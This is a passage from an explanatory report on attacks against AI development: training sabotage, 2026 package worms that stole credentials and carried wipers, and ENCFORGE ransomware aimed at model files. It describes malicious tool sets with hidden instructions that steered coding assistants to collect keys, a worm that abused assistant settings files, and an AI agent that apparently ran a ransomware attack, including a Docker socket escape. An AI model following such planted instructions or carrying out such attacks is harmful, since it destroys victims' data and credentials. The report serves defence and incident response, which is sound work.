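A saboteur might also be able to hide the failure itself, because training involves plenty of randomness. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data. Even with both fixed, two runs without sabotage can produce different results, because computers round their results and many chips may add the same numbers in a different order. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101.

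Suppose clean runs of the same model have test scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a developer makes *n* possibly sabotaged runs and *n* clean ones, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.5 × √(2/*n*). Sabotage that lowers the score by 5 points stands out after one run of each kind, because 5 is about seven times the standard error of 0.71. A drop of 0.3 points reaches two standard errors only when *n* is at least 2/0.09 ≈ 22.2, which means 23 runs of each kind.

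Doing 23 extra runs may be practical for a small experiment, but even one would take too much computing for a run as large as Llama 3's. A developer could instead repeat a short stretch of training on an independent system, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data in the same order. Engineers can make short runs closely repeatable, though this usually slows them down, so even a small difference would then need explaining. This works only if the checkpoint is clean, which has to be checked separately.

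A loss of 0.3 points would make little difference to a finished model, but errors that small could do more harm in research, where developers choose between designs by comparing their scores. If design A is truly 0.2 points better than design B, and sabotage takes 0.3 points off A, the developers are more likely to choose B and build on it. fast16 may have harmed its victims in a similar way, as they might have abandoned a sound design because their results were wrong by a few percentage points. Some strategists have proposed sabotaging rival states' AI projects with a similar aim of delaying them.

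The effects of small changes are also harder to control in AI training than in a physics simulation. The developers of fast16 knew roughly what a 3% drop in pressure would look like on a graph. A small change to one training step has much less predictable effects, and later training may partly undo them because the optimizer keeps adjusting the weights to reduce errors. An attacker would need to keep interfering, for example with malicious code inside the training software, and each change would increase the risk of discovery.

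Evaluations catch only the failures they test for. fast16 did nothing until the simulated material reached a certain density, so every ordinary test of the software would have passed. Someone could similarly try to make a model fail on one kind of question, such as programming in an obscure language, while barely changing its average score. If that language made up 1% of the test and the model went from 80% right to 0% on it, the overall score would fall by 0.8 percentage points. Separate scores for each subject would show the drop, unless the attacker had also tampered with the machine that did the scoring.

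## The 2026 package worms that reached AI developers

The ByteDance intern already had access to the machines he interfered with, but an outsider has to find a way in. In 2026 several worms provided one by infecting packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers download and build on. The infected packages included some from Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models. The worms mainly stole passwords and keys. Several also carried wipers, but the analysts who examined the worms reported no destroyed AI models.

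### How a package worm spreads

Programmers share packages through public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package's maintainer can publish a new version with a publishing token, a string of characters that works like a password. Automated build systems often store a token too, so they can release software without anyone logging in.

Attackers start a package worm by using one stolen token to publish an infected release. npm lets a package run a script during installation, so the malware can start before anyone uses the package. It searches the machine for more tokens, checks the registry to see which packages each token can change, and publishes infected releases of those too. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, described this cycle after finding the same malicious loader in four packages from the software company SAP. As with NotPetya's hijacked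 accounting update, victims install the malware themselves, but a package worm can then spread to other people through the victims' own packages.

A rough formula shows when such a worm grows:

new tokens per stolen token = packages it opens × installations of each before removal × share of those machines with a new, usable token

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen token lets the worm publish infected releases of 20 packages, that 1,000 machines install each release, and that one machine in 500 holds a token the worm has not already stolen. Each stolen token then leads to an average of 20 × 1,000 / 500 = 40 more. If the registry removes each release after 20 installations, each token leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the worm dies out.

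The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was caught before it reached most servers. XZ Utils is a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became a co-maintainer and then published two releases with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through SSH, the usual service for logging in to a Linux machine remotely. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ. The infected releases had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. The backdoor didn't copy itself, and it took its makers far longer than a worm that steals access to many projects, because they had to earn the trust of the one they targeted.

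### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The main chain of attacks in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. On 27 February, an automated GitHub account called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured build process and stole an Aqua access token, according to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). The intruder used the token to delete all 178 published releases of Trivy.

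Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it didn't replace them all at once. Trend Micro quotes Aqua's later admission that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens."

On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials left over from that breach to publish an infected version of Trivy and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. For about 12 hours, a company that requested an old, trusted version by one of those labels received the new malicious code instead. Nobody has confirmed whether TeamPCP had run the bot or took over someone else's access.

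Security scanners make good targets because companies run them inside their build systems, where they can often read the same secrets as the other software there. The infected version of Trivy collected those secrets, including npm publishing tokens. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, describes how TeamPCP used the tokens to launch CanisterWorm, a package worm that researchers first saw on 20 March. It infected 28 packages in its first minute, and the security company Socket later counted 141 malicious files across more than 66 packages.

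LiteLLM's developers also ran Trivy in their builds, without pinning it to a specific version. OpenSourceMalware says the infected scanner took their PyPI token, although LiteLLM's *Security Update* initially described the link to Trivy as only possible. On 24 March, the attackers built two infected versions of LiteLLM on their own machines and uploaded them 13 minutes apart. The malware in the first version ran when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM, while the malware in the second ran every time Python started, even for unrelated work.

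LiteLLM passes requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so a machine that runs it may hold keys for all of them. Datadog Security Labs found that the malware could also spread through Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. If the malware found a suitable Kubernetes credential, it could start its own programs with full privileges on the other machines.

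Many people installed LiteLLM without choosing to. SOCRadar lists several AI tools that could install it automatically, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack when his computer ran out of memory after a code editor extension installed LiteLLM. Like the XZ backdoor, the malware was discovered because it slowed down a machine, so a better-written version might have gone undetected for longer.

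Accounts differ on how long the infected versions were available. GitGuardian (2026) says about 40 minutes, but PyPI (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable, since it imposed the quarantine. It also estimates that people and machines install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40% to 50% of those installations fetch the latest version automatically. That gives:

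1,700 × 152 minutes × 0.4 to 0.5 ≈ 103,000 to 129,000 downloads

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads, which would fit the shorter period better. Neither number is a count of victims, because one build system may download a package many times a day.

In August 2026, analysts at the company Hudson Rock described a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the campaign. They traced 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 organisations. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* warns against treating 2,488 as the number of organisations breached, because a stolen credential doesn't prove that anyone used it. But the archive also contains many working passwords with nothing to identify their owners, so nobody can warn them.

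### The wiper aimed at Iran

On 22 March, TeamPCP added a wiper to the malware it was distributing through CanisterWorm's servers. The wiper looked for machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. If such a machine had access to a Kubernetes cluster, the wiper was designed to erase every machine in the cluster, including those that managed it. Otherwise it would erase only the machine it was on. Machines elsewhere received a backdoor.

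No one has confirmed that the code wiped anything. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Krebs on Security (2026) that there was no reliable way to tell. The attackers kept taking the code down and changing it, so it was active only briefly. Eriksen thought the Iranian theme might just be a bid for attention. At times, the same server sent visitors to a Rick Astley video.

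Even so, the design matters for AI companies because many of them run their models on Kubernetes. This wiper could use a single Kubernetes instruction to start the destructive program on every machine in the cluster, whereas NotPetya had to break into machines one after another. That would stop a service running on the cluster and erase any weights stored on the machines' own disks. Weights in separate storage would survive, unless the cluster held credentials that allowed deleting them.

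The same group, TeamPCP, released the LiteLLM malware two days later. This malware installed a backdoor and collected credentials. It could also take over a whole cluster, and it didn't check whether it was running in Iran, so TeamPCP could have written it to wipe the clusters of AI developers around the world.

### Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and TanStack

Shai-Hulud is a family of package worms that first appeared in September 2025. According to Akamai, its developers added a wiping function later that year, and its source code has since become public. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the May 2026 version to TeamPCP. Because anyone can now copy the code, a resemblance between two worms is weak evidence that the same people made them.

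The May wave began on the 11th with TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. It then spread to packages from Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks the inputs and outputs of AI models. An earlier wave had hit PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. The Hacker News cites a count of more than 170 infected packages, with 518 million downloads between them. That total covers the packages' whole history, so it is a poor measure of how many machines were infected.

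Mistral's infected packages were tools for sending requests to its models and didn't contain the models themselves. Mistral said its investigation pointed to a developer's infected machine. The company's model weights and online service could therefore have been intact while its customers' computers were at risk.

The PyPI version of Mistral's package could also download a program containing a wiper. Microsoft found that on a machine that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, the program had a one-in-six chance of trying to erase everything. If it drew a new random number each time it ran, the chance of at least one attempt in four runs would be 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. A researcher who tested the program once on a machine set up to look Israeli would have had a five-in-six chance of seeing no wiping.

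### What a valid attestation proves

TanStack had taken more precautions than most projects. It had stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and all its maintainers used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. Its packages also came with provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built, but the infected packages had valid attestations too.

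The attackers got their code into TanStack's release process. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project, and TanStack had an automated check that ran code from such proposals. By mistake, the check could also write to the project's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. The attackers submitted a proposal whose code put malicious files in the cache, then waited for a later build to use them.

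About eight hours later, a maintainer approved an ordinary change, which started the usual release process. That process loaded the cache and ran the attackers' code. The code found a short-lived identity token in the build machine's memory and exchanged it for permission to publish on npm. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the attackers published 84 infected versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

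The attestations met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for protecting software builds. A user who checked them would have correctly confirmed that TanStack's release process had built the packages, but would not have learned whether the files used in the build had been tampered with.

Attestations are still useful against simpler attacks. In March, the attackers skipped LiteLLM's build process and uploaded the infected versions themselves. Those files passed the standard check that a package's contents match its recorded fingerprints, because the attackers had supplied the fingerprints too. An attestation from LiteLLM's build system would have been much harder to fake.

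LiteLLM suffered a separate attack in October 2026. After the March attack, the developers had built a new release process with more security checks, but on 21 October that process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. The attackers had stolen the tokens of several maintainers. They used one maintainer's token to override the project's protections and build the release from a lookalike repository, and another maintainer's to pass the approval step, which was supposed to require a second person.

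Another possible check is to rebuild a package independently from its public source code and compare the result with the published one. This works only if a clean build produces the same files every time, and many projects haven't set that up. The table shows how each check would probably have performed, including on the package from the AI company Tensorlake that attackers infected in October.

| Infected release | Where the malicious code entered | Check of the attestation | Independent rebuild |
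|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | The attackers' own machines | Catches it, if the project normally supplies attestations | Catches it |
| TanStack, May | The project's build cache | Passes | Catches it, if the rebuild uses a clean cache |
| Tensorlake, October | The project's own source code | Passes | Passes |
| LiteLLM, October | A lookalike repository | Catches it only if the attestation names that repository and someone notices | Catches it, if the rebuild uses the real repository |

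Tensorlake is the hardest case to detect because the malicious files were in the official source code. Only someone who read the code or watched what the package did when it ran could have found them.

The same limits apply to model files. An attestation could show that a company's training system produced a set of weights, but it would still be valid if someone had altered the training data or software beforehand, as former colleagues accuse the ByteDance intern of doing.

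### Eleven minutes at Tensorlake

Shai-Hulud variants kept appearing after May. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installations. In September, a known version turned up in four new npm releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

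Tensorlake sells sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running AI agents and the code they write. On 8 October, attackers published an infected version of the package that developers use to connect to the service. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers caught it about 11 minutes later. The sandboxes gave no protection because developers install the package outside them, on their own computers and build machines.

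Tensorlake's package gets about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute, which averages about 13 in 11 minutes. If one machine in 500 had a usable publishing token, as in the earlier example, the worm would probably have found none.

The same speed would have helped less at TanStack. Reinhardt says an outside researcher caught the infected releases within 20 minutes, but one of the packages, react-router, had about 12.7 million weekly downloads according to Borecraft (2026). That is about 25,000 downloads every 20 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions.

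The 11 minutes also leave out the time the malicious code spent in Tensorlake's repository. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) dates the first malicious change to 01:20 UTC on 7 October, about a day before the release. The attackers made it under a maintainer's name. Automated scanners check new npm releases closely, but apparently nobody was checking the project's source code as carefully.

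### Malware in a coding assistant's settings

Several of these worms also changed the settings of AI coding assistants, programs that write and run code at a developer's request. SANDWORM_MODE, an early-2026 imitation of Shai-Hulud, spread through npm packages with names similar to those of popular ones. It connected coding assistants to a malicious set of tools that contained hidden instructions to collect keys and passwords.

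SANDWORM_MODE also carried a wiper that was off by default. If enabled, it would erase the user's home directory, which holds their personal files, if the malware lost access to both GitHub and npm. The worm used GitHub to send out stolen data and npm to spread, so losing both would have made the machine useless to the attackers. Some copies had other features disabled too, which suggests that the attackers were still testing the worm.

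The Tensorlake worm used coding assistants to restart itself. When a developer opens a project, assistants such as Claude Code can automatically run a command from a settings file stored with the project. The worm added its own command to that file, so the malware would run again the next time someone opened the project, even after the infected package was removed.

A worm called testmetest used the same method in October 2026. Researchers at the security company JFrog found it in 42 genuine GitHub repositories with 11 owners, according to TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest*. An earlier investigation had concluded that it affected only the attackers' own accounts. The infected files were about 13 MB each, too large for GitHub's search to index, so the first researchers could easily have missed them.

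An investigator who opens a suspicious project in a coding assistant and asks what is wrong with it may therefore start the malware. Similarly, GitGuardian tells users not to run Python or its package installer while checking a system affected by the October version of LiteLLM, because the malware in that version ran whenever Python started.

### When revoking a token triggers a wiper

The usual response to a stolen token is to revoke it immediately, because otherwise it keeps working. On 27 May, someone accidentally published a LiteLLM administrator's key in a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later but didn't revoke the key, and an attacker used it 136 days later, on 10 October.

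In the May wave, however, revoking a token could trigger a wiper. The malware installed a small program that checked with GitHub every 60 seconds whether a particular token still worked. If it did not, the program erased the user's home directory. The token's label was "IfYouRevokeThisTokenItWillWipeTheComputerOfTheOwner".

The Hacker News describes this as an npm token, but the monitoring program tested it against GitHub, and the Tensorlake worm used a GitHub token. It is safer to assume that revoking either kind could set off the wiper. The Tensorlake worm was also less predictable because it would run whatever code the attackers had supplied. The Hacker News calls that code "likely" destructive, while Mishcon de Reya says it was designed to wipe the home directory.

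An AI researcher's home directory may contain unfinished code, experiment results and small models that exist nowhere else. On many shared clusters, it sits on network storage that every machine can reach, so a wiper on one machine could delete files that the researcher uses on all of them. A large model's finished weights are usually stored elsewhere and would be at risk only if the wiper could also reach that storage.

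On an infected computer that holds anything valuable, the safest order of response is:

1. Find every machine that might be infected and cut it off. If one token is on both a laptop and a server, revoking it could wipe both.
2. Copy the disks, so that investigators have evidence and the owner has the files.
3. Remove the monitoring program and everything that could restart the malware, including changes to coding assistants' settings. Rebuilding the machine from clean software is more reliable.
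4. Revoke the stolen credentials from a clean machine.
5. Look for new credentials that the attackers created with the old ones.

The Hacker News recommends taking the first two steps before revoking any tokens, and GitGuardian recommends rebuilding affected systems and then revoking the tokens from a clean machine. Responders have to work quickly, because the attackers can use the stolen tokens until the fourth step.

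Disconnecting an infected machine from the network could set off SANDWORM_MODE's wiper, if it is switched on, because it responds to losing access to GitHub and npm. The May version checked whether a token was valid, so a lost connection might not have triggered it, but a responder may not know which version is on the machine. Pausing a virtual machine, or cutting the power to a physical one, stops any wiper before it can react. Cutting the power also erases the contents of memory, which investigators may want, but that is usually a smaller loss than the files.

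This order is unnecessary for temporary machines. Many build systems create one for each job and delete it afterwards, so a wiper there has nothing valuable to erase. If a token has leaked only from such machines, the owner should revoke it at once.

Waiting for the monitoring program to stop is a poor alternative. Borecraft, citing the security company Wiz, reports that the May version shut itself down after 24 hours. But the attackers could have used the token throughout that time, and the 24 hours would have started later on a machine infected later.

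The fifth step matters because a thief can use one credential to make others. From 10 to 12 November 2026, attackers placed malicious code in 8,093 GitHub repositories to steal keys, including those for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The malware tried to create new access keys in victims' Amazon cloud accounts and to add its own credentials to applications in Microsoft's cloud, which would keep working after the owner replaced the stolen ones. The attackers later removed their code from the repositories, in one case within four minutes, so keys may have been stolen even from a repository that now looks clean.

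### Why thieves carried wipers

The wipers in these worms ran only under narrow conditions, if at all. One checked for Iranian settings, another had a one-in-six chance of running on machines in two countries, and SANDWORM_MODE's was switched off. The credential theft ran on almost every machine the malware could reach. A thief has good reason to limit destruction, because a wiped computer yields no more passwords and alerts its owner at once.

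The wiper triggered by revocation seems designed to make victims hesitate before revoking a stolen token, giving the attackers more time to use it. But the wipers aimed at particular countries brought the thieves no obvious benefit. They may have been political, or for show, as Eriksen suspected.

The stolen credentials may be a greater danger to AI systems than the wipers. The intruder who deleted Trivy's 178 releases in February needed only a token. In March, TeamPCP used another stolen token to rename and deface 44 of Aqua's private repositories in under two minutes. An attacker with a stolen cloud key that permits deleting storage could likewise delete a model's weights, even if the worm had never reached the machines that run the model. The key's owner might have no warning, because the key could be among the many credentials that Hudson Rock couldn't trace.

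The evidence published so far shows large-scale credential theft, but little about what the thieves did with the credentials. OpenSourceMalware links TeamPCP to CipherForce, a ransomware and extortion operation, which suggests that some of the credentials may be used to lock victims out of their systems.

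## ENCFORGE: ransomware written for AI model files

In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack with ENCFORGE, a ransomware program whose targets include most common file formats for AI models. Encrypting a model's files gives the owner a reason to pay, whereas a thief who uses a stolen cloud key to delete them earns nothing. Sysdig also concluded that an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps, had run the attack.

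The fullest account of ENCFORGE is *JADEPUFFER evolves*, by Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research (Clark, 2026). Clark attributes the ransomware to an attacker he calls JADEPUFFER, whose earlier attack on a company's database he described on 1 July in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026). Both attacks went through the same server, and both ransom notes gave the same email address. A copycat could have taken the address from the first report, but would have had little reason to send victims to someone else's mailbox.

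### From Langflow to the whole machine

The attacker got in through Langflow, a free tool for building applications around language models. Versions before 1.3.0 have a code-checking feature that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without a password. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has listed the flaw as exploited since 5 May 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Clark recommends version 1.3.0 or later, which fixes this flaw. But CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws, and The Hacker News recommends at least version 1.9.1, which fixes all three. Operators may have little time to update. Sysdig's researchers saw the first attacks within 20 hours of an advisory on one of the later flaws.

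A Langflow server is worth breaking into because it connects an application to its models, databases and file stores, and often holds the passwords for them. The attacker collected cloud keys, database passwords and access tokens, then tried some of them on other services inside the network. Updating Langflow afterwards would not have cancelled those credentials.

At this point the attacker controlled only Langflow's container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine's files. The attacker used Docker, the software that ran the container, to get out.

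Docker's management service creates and deletes containers, and on this machine it had full administrator rights. Other programs send it instructions through a socket, a channel that appears on the machine as a file. Someone had made that socket available inside Langflow's container, although Clark says Langflow has no use for it. Any program that can write to the socket can have the service create another container with administrator rights and the machine's entire disk attached. An attacker can then use that container to read or change every file on the machine. The attack doesn't require a flaw in Docker, because the service is designed to create containers on request.

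The attacker first tried to download ENCFORGE into Langflow's container, but the file didn't arrive. Sysdig later found it on the attacker's server under a slightly different name, so the attacker may have requested the wrong filename. Over the next few minutes, the attacker wrote a series of scripts that used the socket to reach the host, the machine running the containers. The last script contained instructions to copy ENCFORGE to the host, scan the disk for target files, encrypt them and count the results.

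Clark doesn't give the count. The Hacker News concludes that the published evidence shows an attempt at encryption, but not how many files it affected. The attempt may have failed at the first step. The last script copies ENCFORGE from Langflow's container, but the download that should have put it there had failed, and Clark doesn't explain how the file could have got there afterwards. If the file was never there, the script had nothing to run. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026), however, says that the attacker succeeded in deploying ENCFORGE on the second attempt.

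### Which files ENCFORGE looks for

ENCFORGE has a built-in list of about 180 file types to target. The list includes PyTorch and TensorFlow checkpoints, Safetensors, a standard format for sharing weights, and GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. It also includes FAISS vector indexes and the Parquet and Arrow formats for large training datasets. One run could therefore lock a model, the documents it looks things up in and the data needed to retrain it.

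Clark says that ENCFORGE's makers designed it for AI systems rather than adapting a general file encryptor, but his own findings show that they evidently wanted ordinary business files too. He names 22 file types for models, vector indexes and training data, or about 12% of the 180, though there may be more AI formats among the types he doesn't name. He also names Apple's formats for text documents and spreadsheets, and the code closes Outlook and Word so that it can encrypt the files they have open.

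The best evidence of a particular interest in AI is the program's help text. Operators can add file types to the list, and the examples given are LoRA adapters (small files that adapt a general model to one task) and an old format for model weights. A criminal who mainly encrypted accounts and invoices probably wouldn't think of LoRA adapters.

### Why encrypting part of a file is enough

ENCFORGE generates a new key for each run and uses it to encrypt the victim's files with AES, a fast standard cipher. It then encrypts the AES key with a public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt the AES key, so the victim can't find a usable key by searching the machine.

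In the earlier attack, the script displayed its encryption key once and never stored or sent it. Unless the operator saved that output, nobody could have decrypted the data, even after a payment. ENCFORGE corrects that mistake, so its operator could in principle restore paying victims' files.

To save time, ENCFORGE encrypts only selected regions of each file, as do LockBit and other established ransomware programs. Sysdig hasn't published what share of each file ENCFORGE encrypts. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes each. If ENCFORGE can process 1 GB per second, encrypting the whole model would take 140 seconds, and encrypting 1% would take 1.4 seconds. Security software that watches for sudden changes to files would then have much less time to react.

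The model is unusable either way. Encryption effectively turns weights into random numbers, some of them enormous, and a model with even 1% of its weights replaced this way would probably produce nonsense.

The other 99% might still be worth keeping. Many companies make their models by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on their own data, which usually changes each weight only slightly. If the original model is public, engineers could replace the encrypted weights with the original ones and then train the result briefly. This idea is untested and would depend on which regions ENCFORGE encrypts.

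### Extortion without stolen data

Many ransomware groups copy a victim's data before encrypting it and then threaten to publish it, a threat that works even on a company with perfect backups. ENCFORGE has no code for sending data over a network, and Clark found no website for publishing stolen files. In the ransom note, the attacker tells the victim to email for payment instructions and threatens to delete the decryption key after seven days. A victim who can restore the files from a backup does not need the key.

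Clark doesn't say why the attacker gave up the second threat. The size of the files may be one reason, because sending 140 GB over a 100-megabit connection takes just over three hours, and a transfer that long might attract attention. Leaving out the networking code also makes a program simpler to write.

However, the attacker had collected passwords and keys before trying to run ENCFORGE, and could have used them to copy a model from cloud storage without it. Clark found no evidence that this happened during the session. A victim would still need to replace every credential that Langflow could read.

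ENCFORGE also contains commands that delete Windows' built-in recovery copies. Sysdig's sample is for Linux, where those commands do nothing, but it can still encrypt backups on any attached disk if the files are of the listed types.

### How much the AI agent did alone

Clark's main evidence of an AI agent in the ENCFORGE session is speed. He counts six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds, each correcting a fault in the one before. The timetable in the same report lists seven versions over 5 minutes and 27 seconds, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. Five of the six gaps between versions were 22 to 63 seconds long. A person would struggle to read an error, work out its cause and write a new script in that time.

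The earlier attack supplies more evidence. The attacker created an administrator account on Nacos, a service that stores settings for other programs, but couldn't log in with it. Thirty-one seconds later, the attacker sent a 15-line script that found the fault, deleted the account and created it again correctly. The attacker then encrypted 1,342 sets of configuration data and deleted whole databases. Comments in the code explained each choice, including which databases were most worth destroying. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, whereas language models do it by default.

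The Bitcoin address in that ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a language model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and Clark can't rule out that the operator owns it.

All this makes it very likely that a language model wrote the scripts, but it is weaker evidence that nobody was supervising. A person could have watched the output and occasionally typed a short instruction, and Sysdig never saw the agent's prompt or settings. The longest gap in the ENCFORGE session, 2 minutes and 24 seconds, came just before the version that added live encryption. The agent may still have been processing the results of the trial scan, or a person may have been deciding whether to go ahead.

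The session also doesn't show who wrote ENCFORGE, which was finished before the attack began. Clark considers its detailed help text typical of AI-run attackers, but human programmers write help texts too.

Clark qualified his claims about the first attack soon after publishing them. "A human still set up and pointed the operation," he said, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* adds that a person chose the victim and found the first credentials. With ENCFORGE too, someone presumably had to obtain the program, put it on a server and decide where to send the agent.

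That person may not have been very skilled. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. Walton compares the first attack to an amateur's work because the operator failed to secure either the decryption key or a Bitcoin address for payment. He also worries that people now use the name JADEPUFFER for the AI and forget the person directing it.

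An amateur using an AI agent is still a threat because the technical work costs so little. Researchers at New York University built PromptLocker, an experimental program that was widely reported as AI-powered ransomware before its academic origin became known. According to Tom's Hardware, a complete attack with it used about $0.70 worth of a commercial AI service. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts for each success.

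### Probably a decoy server

Sysdig has disclosed only one session with ENCFORGE and has named no victim. Clark does not say who owned the Langflow server, but it was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to record attacks.

His first report contains several hints that the server was a decoy. He mentions text that someone had "planted" on the target, which the agent read and acted on. He also writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", a common term for an environment that confines a program or an intruder. Sysdig is known to use decoys, and set up a fleet of them to study the later Langflow flaw. The server also still had the same vulnerability when the attacker came back, after Sysdig had published its account of the first break-in. A company would normally have fixed the vulnerability once its security supplier had seen it exploited.

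None of this is conclusive, because companies sometimes also plant bait on working servers. The database server in the first attack seems to have been real, since Clark describes it as a separate production system and blacks out the names of its customer databases.

Decoys can catch real criminals. The security company Sekoia openly ran one that imitated a server for Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. If ENCFORGE's target was also a decoy, the ransomware is still real, but nobody lost a working model in the one known session. Sysdig might also have exposed the Docker socket as bait, in which case the attack is little evidence of how many real Langflow servers have the same weakness.

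Sysdig also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells software that detects such behaviour. In an August press release, Sysdig (2026) promoted a new product for fixing threats "at the speed of autonomous attacks". Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), last updated on 18 October, still describes the account of the first attack as a single vendor's report.

Sysdig published digital fingerprints of ENCFORGE and a rule for detecting it, so researchers who obtain a copy can check what Clark says about the program. His account of the session is much harder to check without Sysdig's own records, and outside comments do little to confirm it. In SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, calls ENCFORGE "an important shift in attacker priorities", but she was responding to Sysdig's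 findings and did not investigate the attack herself.

### What it costs to lose a fine-tuned model

Victims can restore encrypted AI models if they have a backup, because a backup system can copy a file of weights like any other file. Clark writes that they cannot, but later in the same report he describes restoring models from a backup and recommends keeping offline copies. His stronger point is that a company may still lose weeks of training done since its last backup.

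For a company with no usable copy, Clark estimates the cost of rebuilding a typical fine-tuned business model at $75,000 to $500,000, including computing and engineers' time. By comparison, storing a copy of the 140 GB model costs very little. Assume a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, which is close to what large cloud companies have long charged for ordinary storage:

- One month: 140 × $0.02 = $2.80
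- One year: 12 × $2.80 = $33.60

Even at the low end of Clark's estimate, losing one model would cost more than 2,200 years of storage. If a copy would prevent the whole loss, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of needing it is above 33.60 / 75,000, or about 0.045%. If storage cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.45%.

Labour costs more than storage. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends one hour a month updating and testing the copy, the yearly bill rises to $1,233.60. The threshold is then about 1.6% for a $75,000 model and 0.25% for a $500,000 one. Monthly testing might not pay for itself for a cheap model on a well-protected machine, but an untested copy at $2.80 a month almost certainly would.

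Clark's estimate may be too high for many victims. He says that one training run is relatively cheap and that most of the money goes on repeated experiments and the engineers who manage them. A team that has lost its weights but kept its code, settings and notes already knows which experiment worked, so it might need to repeat only the last run. Clark doesn't publish his calculation, so it is hard to tell how much of this he allowed for. He also warns that the ransom could run to millions of dollars, although the ransom note he reproduces doesn't include an amount.

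For other victims the estimate is too low. It leaves out the income a company loses while its model is offline, and it covers only one model. Clark points out that companies often keep several specialised versions on the same storage, where a single run of ENCFORGE could encrypt them all. Rebuilding ten models would cost $750,000 to $5 million at his prices, though the teams could probably share some of the work. Storing full copies of all ten would cost $28 a month. If the versions are LoRA adapters on one public model, the company would need to copy only the adapters, which are far smaller, because it could download the public model again.

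The estimate doesn't apply to companies that train large models from scratch. Llama 3's 864,000 accelerator-days would cost about $41 million at an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, excluding engineers' pay.

The damage is worst for a company that keeps its only copy of the training data on the same machine as the model. Clark says this is common, and ENCFORGE's list covers both model and data files. The company would have to collect and clean its data again, as far as that is still possible, before retraining the model.

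## AiSPY and GPUHammer: ruining a model with small changes

ENCFORGE makes a model unusable by encrypting regions of its files, but changing a handful of well-chosen weights can have the same effect. After such a change, the files keep their names and sizes, and the model still loads and produces output. Researchers have shown this in the laboratory in two ways. GPUHammer disturbs a graphics card's memory until single bits change. AiSPY is a malicious extension to the software that trains and runs models.

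### One flipped bit

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each of them 0 or 1. The common 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, works like scientific notation with powers of two. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold a fraction between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent bits − 15)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits must spell 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of the five bits gives:

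- Before: 01110 = 14, and 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5
- After: 11110 = 30, and 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

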